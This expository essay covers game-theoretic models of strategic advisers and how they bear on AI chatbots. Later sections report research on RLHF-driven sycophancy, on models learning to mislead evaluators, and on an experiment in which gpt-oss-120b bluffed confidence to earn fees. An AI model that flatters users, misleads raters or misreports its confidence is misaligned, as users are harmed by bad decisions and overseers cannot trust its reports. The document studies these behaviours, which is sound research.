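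### Answers the adviser cannot foresee

Some AI advice consistently leans one way, which makes it easier to predict. *Directional AI Advice*, a preregistered field experiment at a Chinese hospital, randomised patients' access to an AI chatbot before their outpatient visits. In the conversation logs, the chatbot routinely cautioned patients against using medications. A doctor who knew this could anticipate the advice without seeing a patient's conversation.

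If the adviser can't predict the AI's exact answer, its best report uses the average of the answers it expects. Suppose the AI is equally likely to say 100 or 120. The adviser still reports 166, but its expected loss rises from 15 to 21, because the manager's decision now varies with the AI's answer. The extra loss is p times the variance of the answer, which is 100 here, times the square of the AI's weight in her decision, which is one third. If she always asks the AI, the adviser now has an expected loss of about 11, whereas it would lose nothing if it could predict the answer.

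An adviser that doesn't know whether the decision maker will consult a second source has to moderate how much it adjusts its report to compensate for that source, because the report's influence depends on whether she does. Uncertainty about what the second source will say doesn't restrain the adviser.

The manager may also believe that her personal AI knows things the adviser can't, perhaps because it has access to her files. Liu and Sinchaisri represent this belief by splitting her uncertainty into a part that both sources can reduce and a part that only the AI can. If each part is half of her prior variance, the adviser's precision falls from 1 to 0.5 and the AI's rises to 1.25. The adviser then reports about 201 instead of 166, and its loss doubles to about 32.

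### Investing in credibility

Rules or professional ethics may stop an adviser from adjusting its number. The adviser can then try to increase the manager's trust in it, for example by obtaining a certificate, adding explanations or finding an independent endorsement.

Suppose the adviser must report its target of 130. With both precisions at 1, the manager chooses 115 without the AI and about 113 with it, so the adviser's expected squared loss is 251. If a certificate raises the adviser's perceived precision to 3, she chooses 122.5 without the AI and 120 with it, and the expected loss falls to 78. The adviser should buy the certificate if its price, in units of squared error, is less than the difference of 173.

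Whether personal AI makes credibility more valuable depends on the AI's answer. If the AI would answer 160, the manager would reach 130 whenever she asked it, even without the certificate, because the high answer would balance her low prior. The certificate would then help only when she didn't ask, and its value would fall to 84.

In this calculation, the certificate changes only how accurate the adviser seems, so the adviser gains just as much from a certificate that reflects no improvement in its forecasts.

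### The City Manager Game

Liu and Sinchaisri studied how people combine two sources of advice by running the City Manager Game as part of a university course. The 69 participants each completed four practice rounds and 32 main rounds. They made forecasts before and after receiving advice from an "enterprise AI", and scored more points for smaller errors. In some rounds, a personal AI or a human expert also gave advice.

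The first block of rounds measured how much weight participants gave each source. The table shows the weights that best fit their final forecasts.

| Advice shown | Own first forecast | Enterprise AI | Personal AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Human expert | 0.45 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Both AIs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | – |

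The results don't show that participants trusted the enterprise AI most. The 95% interval for its weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79. Averaging each participant's ratios lowers that weight to 0.38, below the personal AI's 0.41 and the human expert's 0.44, though none of these differences was significant either.

With both AIs present, the weights imply precisions of 1.07 for the enterprise AI and 0.80 for the personal AI, close to the values of 1 in the worked example. But the model predicts that people will give their own forecast less weight when a second source is added. Using the precisions from the single-source rounds, it predicts a weight of about 0.25 with both AIs present, whereas participants gave their own forecast 0.35, the same as with the enterprise AI alone. The weight on the second AI seems to have come from the weight on the first, as Yaniv and colleagues' work on multiple opinions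 would suggest, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the model's prediction.

The second block tested how often participants would make an effort to get the personal AI's advice. In ten rounds, they had to type a code within a time limit to see it.

| Code length | Time limit | Tried to get the advice | Got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 10 seconds | 54% | 51% |
| 6 characters | 10 seconds | 49% | 43% |
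| 8 characters | 10 seconds | 46% | 40% |
| 10 characters | 10 seconds | 43% | 30% |
| 10 characters | 8 seconds | 42% | 20% |

With the longest code and shortest limit, more than half of the attempts failed. An adviser that knew only how often people tried to consult their AI would overestimate how often the AI influenced them. But every participant got the codes in this order, so some of the decline may reflect boredom or differences between the tasks.

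Participants also differed in how often they consulted the advice, by more than chance alone would explain. If everyone had been equally likely to consult it in each of the two rounds with four-character codes, about 34 people would have done so exactly once. Only 12 did, while 28 never consulted it and 29 consulted it both times. Across all ten rounds, 20 people never consulted the advice and three consulted it every time.

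An adviser can do better if it can identify who is asking. Suppose half of the managers in the worked example always consult their AI and the other half never do. An adviser that can't tell them apart sends everyone 166 and loses about 15 on average. If it can tell them apart, it sends 180 to those who consult their AI and 160 to those who don't, and loses nothing.

The third block tested a simple form of counteraction. The enterprise AI's recommendation was as far from the correct answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so averaging the two gave exactly the correct answer. For example, if the correct answer was 130 and the personal AI recommended 110, the enterprise AI recommended 150.

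In the last part of this block, participants saw the personal AI's advice alongside either counteracting or unadjusted advice. Their average error was 24.9 with counteraction and 30.3 without it. The difference of 5.5 could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5. Only 37 of the 69 participants did better with counteraction.

Counteraction left a large error because participants also gave weight to their own first forecast, and the policy didn't correct for that. In the worked example, a manager who gives equal weight to 100, 110 and 150 decides on 120, still 10 short. Using the weights from the first block, Liu and Sinchaisri calculate that participants' own forecasts contributed an average of 21 units of error and the unequal weights on the two AIs about 5, although the two errors can partly cancel.

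The researchers also scripted the adviser's recommendations in the test from the correct answers, which no real forecaster has. A real adviser that offsets the AI's answer relies on its own target being right. If the AI has noticed something the adviser missed, offsetting its answer removes useful information from the decision.

### Human advisers who take offence

A human adviser may take offence at a second source of advice instead of recalculating the report. PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* describes four experiments by Spassova and Palmeira, with roughly 180 to 300 adults each, on how advisers react when clients also consult AI. Financial and travel advisers often felt offended and were less motivated to work with such clients later, according to Monash University's *Revealed*.

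A less motivated adviser may put in less effort and get a less accurate reading, which could harm the client. The client can't correct for that inaccuracy by working out how much the report exaggerates. Liu and Sinchaisri's model leaves out this harm because its adviser keeps the same information and changes only the report.

### Speakers whose listeners hear many voices

Adding a second source can also lead people to exaggerate when they have no particular rival to offset. In *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026), people exaggerate because each listener averages over many speakers, so each speaker has only a small influence.

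Each person in the model holds an opinion between −1 and 1 and makes one public statement. Everyone then moves their opinion part of the way towards a weighted average of what their neighbours seem to think. Each speaker wants listeners to end up at the speaker's own opinion.

If every listener gives a speaker the same weight w, the speaker wants them to hear the speaker's opinion multiplied by 1/w. Suppose each listener moves halfway towards the average of two neighbours. Each neighbour then has a weight of 0.25, so a speaker with an opinion of 0.2 wants listeners to hear 0.8. If each listener has five neighbours, the weight falls to 0.1 and the multiplier rises from 4 to 10. When listeners give different weights, the multiplier is the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A speaker with one listener at 0.5 and another at 0.1 exaggerates by a factor of about 2.3, because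 a public statement has most of its effect on the listener who gives it more weight.

This multiplier corresponds to the correction for the prior in Liu and Sinchaisri's formula. Munif and colleagues also derive a term that corresponds to the counterweight, which shifts the speaker's target away from what the listeners' other sources are expected to say. This term is zero in the paper's main case, because those sources are neutral on average and the speaker has no predictable lean to offset.

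The manager in Liu and Sinchaisri's paper never asks why the adviser's number is so far from the AI's, and participants in the City Manager Game didn't know that the enterprise AI was counteracting. The network model compares naive listeners like these with suspicious ones.

When listeners are naive, speakers exaggerate until they reach the end of the scale. With a multiplier of 4, everyone whose opinion is more than 0.25 from neutral states the most extreme position available.

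With sophisticated listeners, speakers can credibly convey only the range their opinion falls in, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The ranges are narrow near the middle, where people have little reason to exaggerate, and very wide further out. If opinions are spread evenly and the multiplier is 4, more than 92% of people fall into the two outermost ranges, however many ranges there are. Listeners therefore learn which side almost everyone is on, but very little about how strongly they lean.

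The researchers simulated this on a friendship network of 34 karate club members. Each simulation started from the same set of opinions. Honest statements led the members to a moderate consensus. When members exaggerated to naive listeners, they agreed on an extreme position, while sophisticated listening left them in separate camps, none of them at the extremes. Each simulated member kept the same rule for turning opinions into statements, even as the opinions around them changed.

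## Why an adviser may echo what the decision maker already believes

An adviser that wants to move the decision at hand has reason to exaggerate. An adviser that wants the decision maker to think well of it can have reason to do the opposite and shift its report towards her prior belief, because she judges it partly by how plausible she finds its answers.

Suppose the city manager thinks there is an 80% chance that applications will rise next year. Her new forecasting system is equally likely to be accurate, meaning it is right 90% of the time, or random, meaning it is right half the time. An accurate system would predict a rise 74% of the time (0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.1), and a random one 50% of the time. If she takes the report as honest, she will raise her estimate of the probability that the system is accurate from 50% to 60% (0.74/(0.74 + 0.50)) if it predicts a rise, and lower it to 34% (0.26/(0.26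 + 0.50)) if it predicts a fall.

| Report | Chance that the system is accurate, before she learns the outcome | If the report proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 60% | 64% | 17% |
| Fall | 34% | 64% | 17% |

The manager is reasoning correctly, since an unexpected report is more likely to come from a bad system. But until she learns the outcome, she will trust the system less for predicting a fall, even if the prediction is correct. If its operator wants her good opinion now, the system should predict a rise, whatever its reading is.

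### When checking the outcome is not enough

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that checking the outcome often doesn't remove this incentive. In the paper's model, the expert cares only about seeming able and doesn't know how able he is. The evaluator always sees the truth later and compares it with the expert's report.

If the forecasting system's reading points to a fall, a rise is still the more likely outcome. Readings are right 70% of the time, averaged over the two types, so the reading lowers the probability of a rise only from 80% to 63%. Predicting a rise is therefore more likely to prove right, and on average it would leave the manager 47% confident that the system is accurate, compared with 34% if it predicted a fall. In this two-outcome model, an adviser reports honestly only if the prior probability of the more likely outcome is no higher than the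 adviser's average accuracy. With a stronger prior, a manager who understands the incentive learns nothing from the report.

Checking does help when the prior is weaker. At a prior of 60%, the system would report a fall honestly if the manager had more than a 44% chance of learning the outcome. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) applies this reasoning to news outlets that slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality. The model predicts less slant when customers get independent evidence of the truth, and competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it. Without such checks, the bias can leave everyone in the market worse off.

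Numerical forecasts also lean towards the prior. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that, when beliefs follow a bell curve, an expert who is expected to report his raw reading does best to report his best estimate of the truth instead. In the grant example, he would turn a reading of 140 into a report of 130, and the manager, taking 130 for the raw reading, would discount the same evidence again.

If she realized this and inferred a reading of 140 from a report of 130, the expert would do better to report 122.5, so that she would infer 130. Each further correction she makes brings his report closer to 100, and exact figures stop being credible. He can still credibly tell her whether his reading is above or below her prior, but not by how much, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) explain in the earlier paper *Professional Advice*.

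The expert doesn't gain from this loss of information. If he values reputation in proportion to the manager's estimate of his ability, his average reputation is the same however much he conveys, because a Bayesian manager's estimate after hearing his advice equals, on average, her estimate before it.

An expert who knows his own ability may have the opposite incentive. If the manager takes his number as his best estimate, a figure far from the prior suggests that his information is good enough to justify it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts then want to exaggerate. If she takes the number as a raw reading, experts still lean towards the prior, though the most able lean less.

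### Avoiding the appearance of bias

A decision maker may worry about an adviser's motives instead of its ability. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser that wants exactly what the decision maker wants but might look biased. The decision maker learns the truth after each decision and then consults the same adviser about the next.

Suppose the manager thinks there is an 80% chance that her adviser is unbiased and a 20% chance that it recommends hiring an extra reviewer every time. Hiring is right half the time, and an unbiased adviser's reading is right 90% of the time. If she expects an unbiased adviser to report its reading honestly, she can conclude from a recommendation against hiring that this one is unbiased. A recommendation to hire that turns out to be right lowers her trust slightly, from 80% to 78%, because a biased adviser was slightly more likely to make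 it. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, her trust falls to 29%.

An unbiased adviser may therefore recommend against hiring when it knows hiring is right, so that the manager will listen to it later. It distorts its advice away from the bias she suspects, whatever her prior. Even an adviser that doesn't care about its reputation for its own sake can have this incentive, because it needs her trust to improve future decisions. Morris shows that when future decisions matter enough, the adviser's current advice conveys no information.

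Reputation also has benefits in this model. A biased adviser lies less because it wants to protect its influence, and the manager learns something about which type of adviser she has. Either benefit can outweigh the honest advice she loses. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) adds that unbiased experts sometimes take the suspect position for the sake of their reputation, so the distortion can reverse.

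### Distrust of both consistency and revision

Ottaviani and Sørensen study doubts about an adviser's ability, and Morris studies doubts about its motive. When people doubt both, and the adviser returns to the same question as evidence accumulates, any pattern of advice can look bad. People may suspect bias if the recommendation never changes, or suspect that the adviser didn't know much if it does.

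Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) tested this with 262 participants in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*. A hidden pot was blue or red and held three balls of its own colour and two of the other. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, an adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and recommended a colour. A guesser then chose a colour. The pot stayed the same throughout, and neither player learned its colour until the end. In some groups, guessers knew that the adviser might be paid to promote one colour.

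In theory, a guesser who sees no balls should always follow the advice, because even possibly biased advice is better than none. In practice, guessers with a possibly biased human adviser followed about 75% of recommendations. When the adviser changed the recommended colour, the odds that guessers would follow fell by 57%, and each further repetition of the same colour cut the odds by 22%. When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow, but a change of colour still did. This fits the idea that repetition makes guessers doubt the adviser's motives, while a change makes them doubt the adviser's knowledge.

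Kamijo and colleagues suggest that automated advice could ease the dilemma, but their evidence is weak. Unlike a chatbot, their bot followed a rule that participants had read in advance. Its overall advantage was 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5. When the bot might be biased, a change of colour still cut the odds of following its advice by 53%, almost as much as with a human. Repetition discouraged following less with the bot than with a human, but the bot games had 20 rounds and the comparable human games had 10, so the two groups saw streaks of different lengths.

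### How training on approval rewards agreement

The people who evaluate chatbots may also not know the truth. Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they think is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

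A rater who cannot check an answer is in the same position as the manager before she learns the outcome. If he is fairly sure of his own view, he has reason to think a contrary answer is worse. He may also enjoy agreement. Either way, the reward model learns that agreement scores well, and training can produce *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

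A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. Those odds of 1.5 to 1 become a score difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in a standard reward model. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the original model. The exact solution is

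trained odds of agreeing = original odds · e^(score difference/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a model that agreed with the user 20% of the time would agree 94% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, and other qualities also affect the score, but the example shows how a chatbot can become far more agreeable than its raters asked for.

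The same steps can reward persuasive mistakes. If raters miss an error, a wrong answer that is fluently argued can score higher than a correct answer that is poorly argued. Training then reinforces whatever made the error hard to notice, even if no one intends it to.

Early studies found signs of both effects. Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured sycophancy by making controlled changes to prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that research up to 2024 found that some types of sycophancy grew after RLHF, possibly because raters favoured agreeable answers. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported the other effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After the model was trained, it was no better at the tasks, but human evaluators with limited time approved more of its wrong answers.

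### How much chatbots agree, and what it does to trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models on average sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In another test, with 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts, the average endorsement rate was 47% among replies that took an explicit side. The median model gave 1,432 such replies.

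The human comparison is also not neutral, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which the community had condemned the author, which fixed the human endorsement rate at zero. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative. Their donation experiment gave a fairer comparison, because human and AI advisers had similar instructions and advised the same kind of people. ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%, so sycophancy is common in people too. Outright challenges were rare from both the chatbot (0%) and the human advisers (3%).

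Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of sycophancy on users in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people read a dilemma and imagined themselves as the person at fault. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Each participant got either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. The table shows the effects, measured on seven-point scales.

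| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. This gives developers a reason, separate from RLHF, to keep sycophancy. But the experiments compared two AIs, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from one's flattery and how much from the other's criticism. They also measured intentions rather than behaviour, and the donation experiment shows that a favourable view of an adviser need not change what people do.

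People don't seem to treat agreement as a warning sign. In the donation experiment, participants who found their adviser more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both human and chatbot advisers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased and became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes after talking to them.

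The grant example shows that an echo can raise certainty without improving accuracy. If the adviser simply repeats the manager's prior of 100 and she takes this as an honest reading, her estimate doesn't move, but she now believes her expected squared error has fallen from 1,200 to 300, when it is still 1,200. The weight of advice can't measure this change because it is undefined when the advice equals the prior. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites studies in which users grew more confident without necessarily getting closer to the truth.

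Some of the harm that looks like sycophancy is ordinary error. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points on prompts in which the user expressed a belief. Only the extra 3.4 points reflect a greater pull towards the user's opinion, since the other 7.6 were lost even when the user expressed none.

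Trust can also grow simply because people keep using a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of the user, and others had neither. Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. A study that compares trust before and after a week with a sycophantic chatbot would therefore need a second group using a franker one.

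### Strategy or habit

The expert in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model echoes the prior because he expects to gain from it. A chatbot could give the same answers without expecting any gain, because agreement earned high scores in training. It could also agree because it takes the user's opinion as evidence, which is reasonable up to a point. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites work showing that models move further towards users' beliefs than Bayes' rule allows.

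A chatbot's agreement with a user doesn't by itself show whether it is agreeing strategically, to gain her trust, or out of a fixed habit. A better test would keep the question and the user's opinion the same but change how agreeing affects her trust. If the user will learn the outcome tomorrow, or says that she trusts advisers more when they contradict her, a strategic adviser should echo her less, while one with a fixed habit would keep agreeing. The test would have to use incentives unfamiliar to the chatbot, because training may also have taught it to criticise people who ask for criticism.

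In the coloured-pot experiment, unbiased human advisers changed their recommendation 3.7 times in ten rounds, compared with 2.6 times for the unbiased bot. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that the advisers were overreacting to the latest evidence. Of the unbiased advisers' recommendations, 89.5% matched the majority of the three balls they had just drawn. Biased advisers changed theirs 2.9 times, which was not significantly different, and this is a reason to doubt that the unbiased advisers were trying to look impartial.

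For language models, the closest evidence concerns what a model assumes about its user. *Social Priors* (2026) describes another team's experiments, in which a model's stated assumptions about the user predicted how sycophantic its reply would be. Altering the model's internal representation of those assumptions also changed its sycophancy. In those experiments, an assumption that the user wanted emotional support had a correlation of 0.62 with validation in the reply. *Social Priors* repeated the analysis on a model variant with antisocial tendencies and found almost no such correlation (−0.02). In that variant, the belief that the user was right predicted validation instead (0.35).

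An adviser needs some picture of its listener to act strategically, and these results suggest that models have one and use it. But a habit can also depend on the listener. For example, training might have taught the model to reassure anyone who seems to want reassurance. The experiments changed the model's picture of the user but not what the model stood to gain from agreeing, so they don't show whether it echoes the user strategically or out of habit.

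Which remedies will work depends on whether the adviser echoes the decision maker out of strategy or habit. A manager who promises to check every forecast against the outcome gives a strategic adviser a reason to be frank, but her promise may not change an adviser that echoes out of habit. In either case, it should help if she keeps her own opinion out of the question and asks whether applications will rise instead of writing that she thinks they will. *SWAY* cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was much higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and higher still when they wrote in the first person.

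## How an adviser paid for being used reports its confidence

An adviser paid each time a decision maker uses it has a motive to sound confident enough to get the work. This motive is more direct than a wish for approval, which may lead an adviser to echo what the decision maker already believes. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can do a task herself or hand it to an AI adviser that first states its confidence.

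Suppose a city manager has to assess grant applications. If she does an assessment herself, it costs her effort e and always succeeds. If she pays the adviser a fee c, it may fail. A successful assessment is worth r, so doing the work herself leaves her with r − e. If she thinks the adviser will succeed with probability p, handing the task over is worth rp − c on average. She should hand it over if

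rp − c > r − e, which means p > 1 − (e − c)/r

If success is worth 10, her effort costs 4 and the fee is 2, the threshold is a 0.8 chance of success. Each task she hands over saves her 2 and each failure loses her 10, so she breaks even if one in five fails.

In their experiments, Arghal and colleagues set r = 1, e = 0.5 and c = 0.1, which gives a threshold of 0.6. Each task is either easy or hard for the adviser, which succeeds 85% of the time on easy tasks and 15% of the time on hard ones. Only the adviser knows which kind of task it has, and it reports either high or low confidence. An honest adviser always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Advisers also differ in ability, with able ones finding 80% of tasks easy and less able ones 20%.

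The manager updates her beliefs about the adviser's honesty and ability over two rounds. If she doesn't give the adviser the task, she doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

### When a confident report is worth following

In the last round, the adviser has no future reputation to protect. If the manager hands over tasks only after high reports, a strategic adviser reports high every time. The manager can still benefit from following those reports if enough of them are true.

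Handing over an easy task is worth 0.75 to her, which is 0.25 more than doing it herself. Handing over a hard one is worth 0.05, which is 0.45 less. She therefore needs at least 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 easy tasks for every *bluff*, meaning a high report on a hard task. With the first set of payoffs, where the threshold was 0.8, she would need 13.

| Chance that the adviser is honest | Chance that it is able | Easy tasks per bluff | Last round |
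|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 1.4 | Distrust |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | Conditional trust |
| 30% | 90% | 4.1 | Conditional or blind trust |

Under distrust, the decision maker does every task herself, whatever the adviser reports. Under conditional trust, she hands over a task only after a high report. Strategic advisers then always report high, so a low report can come only from an honest adviser.

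Under blind trust, she hands over every task because she expects the adviser to succeed 67% of the time on average. A strategic adviser gets the work whatever it reports, so it loses nothing by calling some easy tasks hard. If it does this often enough, a low report is no longer a reliable warning, and she is right to ignore it. She would be wrong to ignore it if she were nearly sure that the adviser is honest, because a low report would then be good evidence that the task is hard.

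### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the manager believes that every adviser reports honestly. She then takes a high report to mean an easy task, and easy tasks fail 15% of the time for every kind of adviser, so she will treat any failure after a high report as bad luck. An adviser with a hard task can therefore report high, collect the fee and lose no trust if the task fails.

Bluffing also improves the adviser's reputation. Able advisers have more easy tasks, so if the decision maker starts out thinking the adviser is 50% likely to be able, a high report raises this to 80% and a low report lowers it to 20%. Bluffing earns the adviser more now and does it no harm later, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. This proof excludes last-round outcomes that are worse for both sides than another equilibrium. Without that exclusion, Arghal and colleagues can construct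 a case in which the adviser reports honestly in the first round, but only because it earns the same whatever it reports.

Once the manager expects some bluffing, a failure makes her suspicious. Suppose one failure would cost the adviser the next fee, while a low report would keep it. Let δ be the weight the adviser puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next. Bluffing on a hard task gains δ and loses 0.85·(1 − δ) on average, so the adviser always bluffs if δ is above 0.46. A more patient adviser bluffs some of the time. Bluffing every time is too risky, but if it were always honest, the manager would put failures down to bad luck, and it could then bluff without losing the next fee.

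The next table applies the paper's formulas to a manager who thinks there is an even chance that the adviser is able. It shows how often a strategic adviser bluffs on hard tasks in the first round if the manager hands over tasks only after high reports.

| Chance that the adviser is honest | Patient adviser (δ below 0.46) | Impatient adviser (δ above 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 100% |
| 70% | 33% | 100% |
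| 90% | 100% | 100% |

At 90%, she trusts the adviser so much that one failure doesn't change her mind, so it bluffs every time. At 70%, a bluffing rate of 33% leaves her exactly undecided, after a failure, about using the adviser again. Making the adviser still more patient doesn't reduce this rate, but it does change how often she forgives a failure, because an adviser that cares little about the current fee will risk a bluff only if she is likely to forgive it.

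At 50%, a low report makes the adviser look less able. But because the adviser bluffs on 65% of hard tasks, a low report is also strong evidence of honesty. It raises the decision maker's belief that the adviser is honest from 50% to 74%, just enough to offset the fall in her belief that the adviser is able, from 50% to 20%.

### Hiding from a test

The adviser might also understate its confidence, since it can't fail at a task it isn't given. Suppose again that it loses the next fee if it fails but keeps that fee if it reports low confidence, and that it puts only 5% of its weight on the current fee. For an easy task, with an 85% chance of success, a high report earns 0.05 + 0.95·0.85, or about 0.86 of a fee. A low report earns 0.95, so the adviser would rather turn down the task even though it would probably complete it.

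If the manager hands over tasks only after high reports, the adviser won't keep reporting low confidence on easy tasks to avoid being given them. If an easy task were worth avoiding, a hard one would be even more worth avoiding, because it is far more likely to fail. The adviser would then never report high confidence on a hard task, and the manager would treat failures after high reports as bad luck. Since those failures wouldn't lower her trust, the adviser would have no reason to avoid easy tasks.

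Arghal and colleagues prove that understatement can occur in equilibrium only if the manager treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. A strategic adviser then calls easy tasks hard in order to get them, and calls some hard tasks easy. Honest advisers report truthfully, so the manager can read reports this way only if she thinks the adviser is more likely to be strategic than honest.

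The fee discourages an adviser from hiding how good its advice is. In a model by Camara and Dupuis (2015), an expert whose only reward is a reputation advises against acting, because inaction reveals less about the quality of the advice.

### Building credibility and spending it

An adviser with hidden motives may have good reason to be honest for a long time. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision maker who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. At some point, the adviser may gain by exploiting that credibility.

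Suppose an adviser expects to earn $10 from each of 20 future tasks if the manager keeps trusting it, and nothing once she catches it in a lie. Getting caught would lose it $200, so a lie that earns $50 isn't worth telling, but one that earns $300 is. When only one task remains, almost any lie is worth telling. A long record of honesty on small tasks is therefore weak evidence of how the adviser will behave on a large one.

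The same cycle appears in the Confidence Game. A patient strategic adviser gives up the fee on some hard tasks in the first round to build a reputation for honesty, then bluffs on every hard task in the second. But it is never completely honest in the first round, because the manager doubts its ability as well as its motives and so has more than one explanation for what she sees. She also learns nothing from the outcome of a task she keeps, whereas the decision maker in Sobel's model doubts only the adviser's motives and learns about them whatever she does.

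Reputation can also partly replace the published, binding rule that an online marketplace used for its fraud warnings. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, study an adviser that stays honest to be believed later. After each period, the people it advises get an imperfect signal of what it knew. This adviser can earn as much through reputation as it would under a binding rule only if the best binding rule is an honest one.

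### A language model in the adviser's role

Arghal and colleagues tested how a language model plays this game. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and told it before each report whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, so it did not have to estimate its own ability. In the prompt, they explained the payoffs, gave the user's beliefs about how likely the model was to be honest and to be able, and told the model to choose the report that would maximise its weighted fees over the two rounds. They tried 25 combinations of these beliefs with each of four values of δ, and collected 20 reports on each kind of task in every case, or 4,000 in total.

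The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had only a 15% chance of completing, and on 98% of the easy ones. The next table compares its bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate. Trust is "secure" if the user would still trust the model after one failure, and "fragile" otherwise.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure trust, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
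| Secure trust, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile trust, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile trust, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

In the first three columns for fragile trust, the model's average bluffing rate is close to the equilibrium rate partly by coincidence. Across individual combinations of beliefs in these cases, the equilibrium rate ranges from 14% to 93%, while the model's stayed between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold of 0.46, as the theory predicts, but the increase was just as large when trust was secure, where δ should make no difference.

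The model had also forecast its total earnings from each report. When the totals differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95% of the time, so it was acting on its own forecasts. The forecasts were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When trust was secure, it expected less than half of the next fee, although no report could lose it that fee.

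The model rarely understated its confidence. It reported low confidence on 33 easy tasks out of about 2,000. Seven of these reports were the best choice available, because the model's own bluffing had left it with a lot to lose from a failure.

These results show that the model will misreport its information when instructed to maximise its fees, but not that an assistant would do so without such an instruction. The prompt also gave the model the role of a strategic adviser and stated that such an adviser's reports need not be true. The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings of the prompt, and the main results come from the wording with the lowest rate.

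In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once when simply asked for an answer and its confidence, and once as the adviser in the game. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Right answers | 73% | 67% |
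| Overconfidence | 10 points | 19 points |
| Extra confidence when right, compared with when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Right answers when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The model's overconfidence doubled in the game, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than from bolder claims. Arghal and colleagues tried three changes to the game prompt and found a similar drop in accuracy each time, so the cause of the drop is unknown. The loss of information in the model's confidence reports is better evidence of strategic reporting. In the game, its confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and it reported complete certainty 56% of the time.

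### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who trusts the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest adviser. They attribute 71% of that loss to information missing from the reports, which the user can't recover however well she understands the adviser.

Suppose that, in a single round, the manager thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or less able. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy, and an honest adviser would gain her 50·0.25 = 12.5. If strategic advisers bluff on 56% of hard tasks, she also gets 14 bluffs and loses 14·0.45 = 6.3, about half the gain. She can't avoid this loss even if she knows how often advisers bluff, because she can't tell which 14 of the 64 high reports are false. There are still 3.6 easy tasks for each bluff, so she does best to follow every high report.

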